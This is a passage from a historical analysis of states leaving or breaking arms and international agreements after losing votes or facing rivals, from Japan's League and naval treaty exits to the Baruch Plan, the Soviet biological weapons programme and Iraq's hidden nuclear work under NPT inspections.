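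| Agreement | Decision against the state | Notice given | Exit took effect | Disputed activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Lost 42–1, 24 February 1933 | 27 March 1933 | 27 March 1935 | Open |
| Washington Naval Treaty | No vote; rivals refused parity in late 1934 | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 | Largely hidden |
| International Whaling Commission | Lost 41–27, 14 September 2018 | 26 December 2018 | 30 June 2019 | Open |
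| Landmine ban (five states) | None | June to August 2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 | Open |

In September 1931 Japan's army began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The next month the League's Council voted 13 to 1 to set a deadline for the troops to withdraw, but the resolution needed unanimity, so Japan's vote blocked it. China then took the dispute to the Assembly, under a procedure that disregarded the two parties' votes. The Assembly adopted a report that called on Japan to pull its troops back and refused to recognise the state it had set up in Manchuria. Only Japan voted against the report, and Siam abstained. The Japanese delegation then walked out.

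The vote seems to have prompted Japan's exit from the League, since the cabinet had decided a few days earlier to leave if the Assembly adopted the report. The vote cannot explain the occupation of Manchuria, which had begun seventeen months before. Japan suffered little at first from leaving. The League imposed no sanctions, and Japan kept the Pacific islands that it governed under a League mandate. The League fared worse, falling from 58 members at its height to 23 when it dissolved in 1946. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that withdrawals by founding members, such as Japan, hasten an organisation's end.

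The naval case involved a strategic technology but no vote. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan's battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the British or American total. In talks in London in late 1934, Japan asked for equal limits, and Britain and the United States refused. Their refusal was probably not decisive, because the Japanese cabinet had decided in September, before the talks began, to end the treaty. Under Article XXIII, notice from one party ended the treaty for all five, so Japan's exit also freed its rivals from their limits.

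Japan concealed its naval building both before and after the treaty expired. While the limits still applied, it built cruisers above their announced size and hedged by laying down auxiliary ships that it could quickly convert into aircraft carriers. It also began designing the battleship *Yamato* in 1934. The navy started building the ship in November 1937, ten months after the treaty had lapsed, so it broke no agreement, but it still hid the construction behind screens. In February 1938 the government refused to tell Britain, France and the United States whether it was exceeding the old limit of 35,000 tons per ship. The three powers assumed that it was and raised their own limit to 45,000 tons, but the *Yamato* came to more than 60,000.

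So a state may leave a treaty and still keep its programme secret. After Japan left, it had no treaty partners to deceive, but it still wanted a head start over rivals with larger shipyards. A state that left an agreement on any technology where being first matters would have the same reason to hide its progress.

Whaling is hardly a strategic technology, but Japan's case shows how long an outvoted state may stay in a treaty. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, by 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions. The whaling convention lets a member exempt itself from such a decision by objecting in time. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It kept whaling under another provision, which lets governments issue their own permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International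 Court of Justice ruled, by 12 votes to 4, that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify.

At the commission's 2018 meeting Japan proposed to allow some commercial whaling again and to make later rule changes easier to pass. It lost, announced its withdrawal in December and resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019, the day after its membership ended. This was 36 years after the original defeat. Japan had spent most of that time using the convention's loopholes, and it left only after the court had narrowed the most useful one and the other members had refused to change the rules. Leaving also reduced its access to whaling grounds, because it stopped whaling in the Antarctic and confined its hunt to its own waters.

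Other whaling states were quicker to leave and often came back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas record that the Netherlands left in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. Iceland left in 1992, after the moratorium, and returned ten years later.

### Leaving the landmine ban without a lost vote

In 2025 five states gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. They did so because of Russia, which borders all five and had invaded Ukraine in 2022, not because they had been outvoted. In March the Polish and Baltic defence ministers had recommended withdrawal in a joint statement, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly.

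The five governments that left within two months were responding to the same threat at the same time, although their exits may look like the contagion that appears in the statistics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas make a similar point about the whaling states, which left in clusters because they shared a grievance. The Finnish parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, so there was little domestic opposition to block the decision in the way Weyrauch describes.

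Article 20 of the convention requires a departing state to give the other parties six months' notice, and withdrawal cannot take effect while that state is in an armed conflict. The rule was therefore most restrictive for Ukraine, the party in the greatest danger, which was at war and could not leave in time to use mines lawfully. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead, although the text does not provide for suspension.

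None of the five states that left had much reason for secrecy. They wanted mines to deter an invasion, and mines deter only an invader who knows they may be there.

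## Why did the Soviet Union run secret programmes with and without a lost vote?

The Soviet Union developed both nuclear and biological weapons in secret, but it lost a vote only over nuclear weapons. In December 1946 a UN commission endorsed an American plan to control atomic energy despite Soviet objections. About 25 years later, Soviet diplomats helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), largely on terms that suited them, while their government prepared to violate it. The comparison is loose, because different leaders made the decisions and the bomb project broke no treaty, but the dates can still show whether a defeat came before the decision to build.

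### What the Baruch Plan proposed

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada, and only the United States had the bomb.

American policy began with a March 1946 report from Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public power administrator. Their scientific advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspectors alone could not stop governments from diverting uranium to weapons. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run every plant with military uses. National governments could still operate power stations under licence. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain too much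 if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only in the last stage.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts how Baruch made the proposal tougher. His plan left mining and refining to private industry, began with a survey of Soviet resources, and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. It also threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.

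Baruch wanted to remove the veto because a permanent member that broke the agreement could use it to block its own punishment. Several prominent Americans, including Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, thought this was a mistake. They pointed out that if a great power built bombs in breach of the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and the other parties could go to war with or without the Security Council's approval. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant, and suggest that Baruch had stressed it so heavily to the American public that he could no longer give way.

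The Soviet government cared about the veto for a different reason, which was that the United States and its allies dominated the UN. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any control agency to be American in practice. Soviet diplomats later complained that the agency would act against violators by majority vote, and that Washington could always count on a majority. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have faced repeated votes on its most important weapons programme and had little chance of winning them.

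### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's. It would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council, with its veto, would oversee the system. The United States found this plan unacceptable because it would have had to disarm almost at once.

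Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. The Baruch Plan required Moscow to disclose its progress and supplies at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still abandon the process.

The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. In October Skobeltsyn warned his superiors that they seemed to oppose any verification. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the idea on 9 November. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes the exchange and draws on cables from Stalin's personal papers. The offer did not give up the veto, since the inspectors would have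 worked within the Council's system.

Baruch pressed for an immediate vote, but most of the commission's members opposed him and he had to make his first concession, as Time's *The Inflexibles* reported. After 82 meetings, the commission approved its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable sent that evening, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), confirms the count. Gromyko objected that the report placed the control system outside the Security Council, amounted to rewriting the UN Charter and failed to make a ban on atomic weapons the first step. According to a New York Herald Tribune article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the approved text kept Baruch's demand that no state be able to veto punishment for a violation.

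The Soviet Union lost this vote, but the decision did not bind or condemn it, so it was not outvoted in the strict sense. The commission could only send its report to the Security Council, where Moscow did have a veto. Time noted that the next two steps would both require unanimity. The plan went no further, although the General Assembly endorsed the majority's approach by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948. The Soviet bloc lost again, by 47 votes to 5, on the UN General Assembly's *International control of atomic energy* (1950). Both Assembly resolutions were also recommendations, and the Soviet Union had tested a bomb by the time of the second.

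### The bomb project came before the vote

| Date | Diplomacy | Soviet bomb project |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1943 | None | Igor Kurchatov becomes scientific head of a small project |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Stalin orders a crash programme |
| January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the Atomic Energy Commission | Work continues |
| June 1946 | Baruch and Gromyko present their plans | Work continues |
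| 25 December 1946 | The commission is finishing its report | The first Soviet reactor starts up |
| 30 December 1946 | The commission votes 10–0 | Work continues |
| 29 August 1949 | Talks are deadlocked | First Soviet test |

Stalin ordered the crash programme sixteen months before the vote and five months before the commission existed, so losing the vote cannot have caused it. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the decision to speed up the work to the American use of the bomb. According to Holloway, Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gains from its monopoly on the bomb.

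A lost vote might still have made an existing programme larger or faster, but the Soviet project had little room to grow or speed up. It already had Stalin's backing, and the security chief Lavrenty Beria was in charge. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that it cost more in absolute terms than the American project. The Soviet Union had also won a diplomatic success just before its defeat, when a committee of the General Assembly unanimously adopted an arms-reduction resolution on 14 December 1946 that included most of Molotov's wording. The crash effort continued after both the resolution and the lost vote.

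No treaty prohibited a Soviet bomb in 1946, so Stalin did not need the commission's permission, and the vote did not remove any legal way to build one. The project also does not look like insurance against losing a vote, because Stalin would have had to expect a vote in August 1945, before governments had agreed on a body that could hold it. Once talks began, though, the project meant he could let them fail.

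The project was lawful, but the Soviet government had other reasons to keep it secret. Foreign inspectors could have helped an enemy find and bomb the plants, and a known lack of progress would have weakened Soviet diplomacy. The government partly revealed its ambition in October 1946, when Molotov warned the UN General Assembly that one side's atomic bombs might meet "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" on the other.

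American officials therefore had reason to expect a Soviet bomb, but they misjudged how soon it would come. In 1948 Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Narang classes the Soviet Union as a sprinter, but its example shows that sprinters may still hide their progress.

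### Could Stalin have accepted any plan?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined" because there were several obstacles, and removing one would probably not have been enough. Any transition had to proceed in stages, and every possible order favoured one side. Monitoring strict enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to strike. Coe and Vaynman identify the same trade-off in arms control generally.

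American support for giving up the bomb was also weak. The United States was demobilising its army and wanted atomic weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Many officials expected the monopoly to last for years and saw little urgency in preventing an arms race. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration was negotiating only for propaganda by mid-1946. Soviet leaders had similar motives and also hoped to learn about the American programme.

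Those who blame Baruch can point to the milder report he started from, which neither abolished the veto nor threatened atomic attack. Its drafters sincerely believed that it could work, but it had a serious technical flaw because it relied on the idea that uranium and plutonium could be made useless for bombs and still fuel power stations. Other scientists criticised this idea as soon as the report became public. The report also left the American bombs until last and did not say when the United States would stop making more. Restoring the veto would have left a major Soviet objection in place, since *Pravda*'s detailed attack on the Baruch Plan concentrated on the stages.

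The evidence about Stalin also suggests he would have refused. He opposed foreign inspection missions on Soviet soil, and the offer of November 1946 does not prove that he had changed his mind. Holloway thinks Soviet leaders wanted a coherent alternative to the American plan, whether or not they believed agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. The recollection is late, but Gromyko conducted the negotiations, and his account fits the dates.

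The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Moscow about the bomb and start talks before anyone used it. Neither acted on the idea, so nobody knows how Stalin would have replied. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have much less Soviet evidence than American, and that this is a single case. The order of events is therefore far more certain than any claim about what Stalin might have accepted. Writers on AI mostly treat the plan's failure as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

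### A biological treaty on Soviet terms

Before Beria ran the bomb project, he ran the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which he took over in 1939, as *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) notes. Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy when the programme started in 1928. It more likely grew out of the Russian Civil War, when epidemics killed enormous numbers of people and showed the new government what disease could do to an army.

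The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them. Until 1971, the Soviet Union opposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text and dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

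At the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet Union's offensive biological weapons programme. A few months later, the Soviet Union signed the BWC, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and would forbid such a programme. It also became one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and receive other states' ratifications. The programme became illegal when the convention entered into force in March 1975.

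Nobody had outvoted the Soviet Union or denied it supplies. It had obtained a treaty text that provided for no inspectors, so it could sign without exposing its laboratories. Downs and colleagues argue that states mostly sign treaties they are willing to keep, but the Soviet Union could sign one it intended to break because signing had almost no drawbacks. The treaty also made cheating more valuable, because it restrained any rival that obeyed.

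### Biopreparat and its civilian cover

The Soviet government created Biopreparat in the early 1970s to run much of the expanded programme. Officially, it was a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines, and it did make some. Its secret task was code-named Ferment, according to CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where Leitenberg worked. Through Biopreparat, the military could draw on civilian scientists and buy equipment abroad without revealing who would use it.

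Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme. The others belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an Aral Sea island. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin production if leaders expected a major war with the United States. Ken Alibek, a senior official who later left for America, put the workforce at about 60,000, half of them in Biopreparat.

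Few of these people knew the whole plan. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how leaders made the main decisions. Authority lay with a directorate of the General Staff, the commission that supervised the defence industry and a small group of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences. Telling so few people protected the secret, and it left most of the witnesses who later spoke out able to describe the institutes better than the motives behind them.

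### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In the programme's worst known accident, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They gave the same explanation in March 1980, when the United States asked Moscow about the outbreak during the BWC's first review conference.

The meat story remained credible for more than a decade because no inspectors were there to test it, and some American scientists found it plausible when Soviet doctors presented it to them in 1988. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson finally interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility. The accident had killed dozens of people in a large city and aroused strong suspicion abroad,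 but suspicion alone did not stop the programme.

The decisive information about the programme came from people inside it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a much larger effort than Western governments had known about. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found for their 2012 history of the programme that American intelligence on it had been poor, especially in the 1970s. In January 1984 the United States had formally accused Moscow of violating the convention, but it could not then show the programme's scale. Nearly eighteen years passed between the decision to expand the programme and Pasechnik's defection.

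The programme continued for some time after its discovery. British and American officials protested in March 1990, and between May 1990 and July 1991 they raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times, according to Leitenberg. They kept their protests largely private, apparently because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev while he was negotiating an end to the Cold War. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes internal papers which show that the leadership debated the cover-up and chose to continue it even after Pasechnik had begun to talk.

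Moscow faced a much smaller penalty after discovery than in the model. The programme continued for at least two more years, and the complaints were mainly private. The Soviet Union was a nuclear power with a Security Council veto, and Western leaders wanted its cooperation on German reunification and arms control. A low penalty and a low chance of discovery had both made cheating attractive.

### Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

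Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief official in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, became leader of an independent Russia at the end of 1991. Under American pressure, he admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March of that year. In May he also acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. He promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officials responsible for it, but Leitenberg writes that he did neither.

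Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* credits the defections of 1989 and 1992 with revealing the programme's full extent. In September 1992, prompted by fresh defections, Britain and the United States said that the work was still going on and persuaded Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to open its military biological sites to visits.

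The visits began with civilian sites, and Russian teams went to American and British facilities in return. But the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting the military laboratories. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for gradually undermining the talks from 1993 until they ended in 1996. By then Yeltsin had lost interest, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton.

Western funding gained more access than the formal talks did. American and European programmes paid former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes to take up civilian work, and scientists who accepted had to let foreigners visit. Leitenberg considers that these visits gave good assurance about the converted sites. The Ministry of Defence did not need the money as those institutes did, and its three main biological facilities stayed closed.

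### Why break a treaty it had helped to write?

The lack of inspectors explains how the Soviet Union could cheat for so long, but not why it wanted to. The United States signed the same convention, also without inspections, after destroying its own stocks. The Soviet programme also predated the convention by more than forty years.

Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Alibek said he believed this until December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no evidence of cheating. His account suggests that people inside the programme could sincerely hold this belief. The belief is a less convincing explanation for the leadership's actions, because Soviet intelligence services searched for a hidden American programme for two decades and never found one.

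American deception may have encouraged the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to suggest that the work was secretly continuing. Senior officials in Washington learned of this only in early 1971 and stopped it by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet Union decided to expand its programme. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff suggested in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that such deception may have backfired.

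The best-informed historians have judged the deception's effect differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 book. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as writing that it might have led to a massive expansion of the anthrax programme. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the BWC. Both judgements could be right, since false reports might have enlarged one part of a programme that leaders would have expanded anyway.

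Leitenberg also notes that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the American deception. This is weak evidence, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The interviews are stronger evidence, because former officials could have used the deception to blame the United States, yet their accounts left Leitenberg unconvinced that it had mattered.

The interests of soldiers and scientists better explain why the programme persisted. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, promoted the military uses of molecular biology while Soviet biologists were trying to recover from decades of political interference. Weapons work brought the biologists money, new institutes and access to foreign research, and the military gained an arsenal and a directorate to manage it. This network could then resist political leaders who had less information.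 Military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, Leitenberg writes, and those who advised Yeltsin in January 1992 to continue the programme kept their posts.

This account is strongest for the years after 1985, when the programme survived even as the Cold War was ending. It is weaker for 1971. Scientists could lobby, but Leonid Brezhnev's leadership still had to decide that the weapons were worth having, and nobody has found a record of its reasons. The intended targets are also uncertain. The Soviet delivery systems that Leitenberg describes could not reach the United States apart from Alaska, so he infers that they were for use in Europe or against China. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not settle the programme's purpose. None of the explanations they consider depends on a lost vote, and Moscow had not been outvoted on any part of the treaty.

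### Accusations that nobody can check

The United States still accuses Russia of violating the convention. In its annual arms control compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme and absorbed the Soviet one without dismantling it. The department cites continued renovation in 2024 at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once worked on viruses for weapons. It also says Russia's yearly declarations to other parties have been incomplete and misleading since 1992. The United States has imposed sanctions, including measures in May 2024 against three Russian government bodies and four companies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons.

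Russia rejects the charge. By 2012 it had gone back on Yeltsin's admission and officially held that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman dismissed the American compliance report of 2021 as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia has also made its own accusations against US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. In June 2026 its Defence Ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its claim that the laboratories did military biological work, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026).

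The Russian denial of the Soviet programme conflicts with Yeltsin's statements, the Politburo papers and the testimony of people who worked in it. The present-day accusations are harder to judge. The ministry pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases, but public health laboratories study them too. Construction at Sergiyev Posad does not prove an offensive purpose, and the State Department's public report gives few details of the evidence behind its assessment. Because an activity's legality under the BWC depends on its purpose, an outsider would need to see the work and question the people doing it. No foreign inspector has been able to do that at Russia's three main military biological laboratories.

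## Why did Iraq and Libya build in secret inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Soviet biological programme faced no inspectors. Iraq and Libya were subject to inspections as members of the NPT, but both still pursued nuclear weapons in secret for years. Neither had lost a vote before starting. Iraq had been working on weapons for nearly ten years when the first formal decision was made against that work, and Libya had already given up its programme when the first was made against it.

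| | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|
| First considered or sought a bomb | 1971 | 1970 |
| Joined the NPT | 1969 | 1975 |
| Began substantial secret work | Late 1981 | Early 1980s |
| Other states discovered it | Mid-1991 | About 2002 |
| Detection lag | Nearly 10 years | About 20 years |
| First formal decision against it | April 1991, Security Council | March 2004, IAEA Board |

### Iraq's open reactor

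According to Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons two years after joining the treaty because it feared an Israeli arsenal. Around 1974 it asked France for a type of reactor well suited to producing plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which the French called Osirak, that was much less suited to producing plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, whatever its declared purpose.

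Iraq would have found it hard to take that step at Osirak itself. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors were due to visit as often as every two weeks. Reiter argues that they would have noticed any attempt to divert plutonium and that France would then have stopped supplying fuel. Some critics thought Iraq could keep the inspectors out on a pretext. It did so for a few months in 1980, after Iranian aircraft bombed the site, but some French technicians stayed and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

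Israel would not rely on these checks. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished reactor in less than two minutes. Fields reports in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that they killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack twelve days later, so Iraq, which Israel had blocked by force, had just won a vote when it made its programme secret.

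### The hidden programme

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. He told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent, and that the goal was now to build one in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards.

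These figures are rough. *Don't believe Bibi*, in +972 Magazine, quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, who put the hidden programme at 5,000 people. That would still mean a twelvefold increase in staff. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from former insiders who contradict one another, and critics have accused one of them, the physicist Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating.

Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT. He argued that withdrawal would look like proof of Iraq's intentions, and said, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Israel had bombed the Osirak reactor while it was under inspection, so Iraq could hardly expect other states to leave an openly military one alone. Membership also provided cover. IAEA inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and Iraq let the world infer that its nuclear ambitions had ended. Meanwhile, the KGB taught Iraqi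 officials how to disperse and disguise their new buildings.

With the reactor gone and France unwilling to rebuild it, Iraq turned mainly to enriching uranium, but made little progress for years. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be, as Braut-Hegghammer (2016) recounts in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody dared tell him. They eventually blamed an agency run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of them. Kamil ignored a rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990.

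### Did the raid speed Iraq up?

The Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025 revived an old argument about Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions plainly survived the raid, although Amos Yadlin, who flew on it, wrote in 2025 that it had "eliminated" them, in an article quoted by the Libertarian Institute. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes the more careful claim that the raid set back a programme still in its early stages.

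The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from new Iraqi sources, disputes that Iraq had much of a weapons programme for the attack on Osirak to set back. Her *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concluded that the attack triggered a covert programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. She describes the earlier effort as "directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields). Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to train its scientists in the skills they would need if it later acquired a better reactor that nobody inspected.

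Historians who think Saddam was committed to getting a bomb before Israel's raid rely on records that American forces captured in 2003. *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) describes these records, which include the transcript of a meeting in March 1979, more than two years before the raid, where Saddam discussed his plans to get a bomb. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), Brands and Palkki argue from the records that his aims were mainly offensive. He hoped that an Iraqi bomb would cancel out Israel's and let him fight a long conventional war against it. On this reading, the raid did not give Saddam his motive. The Jerusalem Center's *Lessons for Israel from Captured Iraqi Nuclear Documents* notes that he had been talking about the importance of nuclear weapons since 1978.

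The captured records are good evidence that Saddam wanted a bomb, but he could have wanted one for years without organising anyone to build it. The scientists' accounts are better evidence of the work they were doing. Together, the two sources suggest that the raid turned his ambition into a large, funded programme.

It is harder to say whether Iraq would have started such a programme anyway. Reiter accepts that good inspections at Osirak might eventually have driven Iraq to work in secret, but thinks the raid probably led it to do so sooner. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), the war and the raid together ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms, so the bombing was not the only reason the programme became secret.

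Jeremy Tamsett makes the best case that bombing Osirak usefully delayed Iraq's nuclear programme, an argument Reiter sets out in order to rebut. Tamsett points out that Iraq had no bomb by 1991, and says that enrichment caused supply and engineering problems that the reactor would have spared it. His argument works only if Iraq could have got enough plutonium out of Osirak while the French were watching. Tamsett's estimate of the reactor's output is about three times Israel's. The US Congressional Research Service thought that Iraq would most likely have needed ten to thirty years to produce enough for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. Iraqi scientists had also not finished designing a weapon by 1991, and they would have needed a design whichever material they used.

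Reiter's argument about delay is therefore stronger. The raid destroyed a reactor that foreigners could monitor, and Iraq replaced it with plants they did not know about.

### How inspectors missed it, and how they found it

Before 1991 the IAEA inspected Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year. Its inspectors visited the facilities that Iraq had declared, which occupied not much more than a quarter of the site (Thorne 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). They checked that declared material was where Iraq said it was, which they could do well without learning anything about the undeclared buildings nearby.

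After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it on 3 April 1991 to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related plants, and gave the IAEA new authority to inspect any site it suspected. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had no such material. The first inspectors arrived in May and found bombed buildings that Iraqis had stripped of equipment and, in some places, wrecked further. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose.

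Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha, which turned out to be parts of enrichment machines. The second team traced them to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors arrived at the next camp without warning. While the guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

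On 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors seized papers on weapons research from a building in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for several days to try to get the papers back. Iraq acknowledged the weapons research in October. The IAEA then spent years dismantling the programme and by October 1997 saw no sign that Iraq could still make weapons material in any useful quantity, as it told the Security Council (IAEA, 2003).

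The detection lag of nearly ten years is counted from Jafar's return. It is eleven and a half years if counted from December 1979, when Saddam supposedly ordered his scientists to build a weapon despite the NPT, but the evidence for that order is Hamza's memoir. In August 1981 US State Department analysts warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb, but such warnings did not reveal where the plants were. Finding them took Iraq's defeat in a war, unusual legal powers and satellite-age intelligence. Without the invasion of Kuwait, the programme might have gone undetected until Iraq had a bomb.

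### The Additional Protocol

Iraq's deception convinced IAEA members that inspectors, who had mainly confirmed states' declarations, also needed to look for undeclared activity. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must tell the IAEA about a much wider range of activities, including uranium mining, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment. It must also describe every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take samples to check for traces of hidden work.

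Under these rules, inspectors could have asked to see the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha. Tarmiya would have been harder because Iraq had not declared it as a nuclear site, and inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about it, which foreign intelligence could have provided. The larger weakness is that the protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can refuse it or delay accepting it. Libya accepted it only on 29 December 2003, ten days after publicly renouncing its weapons programme.

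### Libya goes shopping

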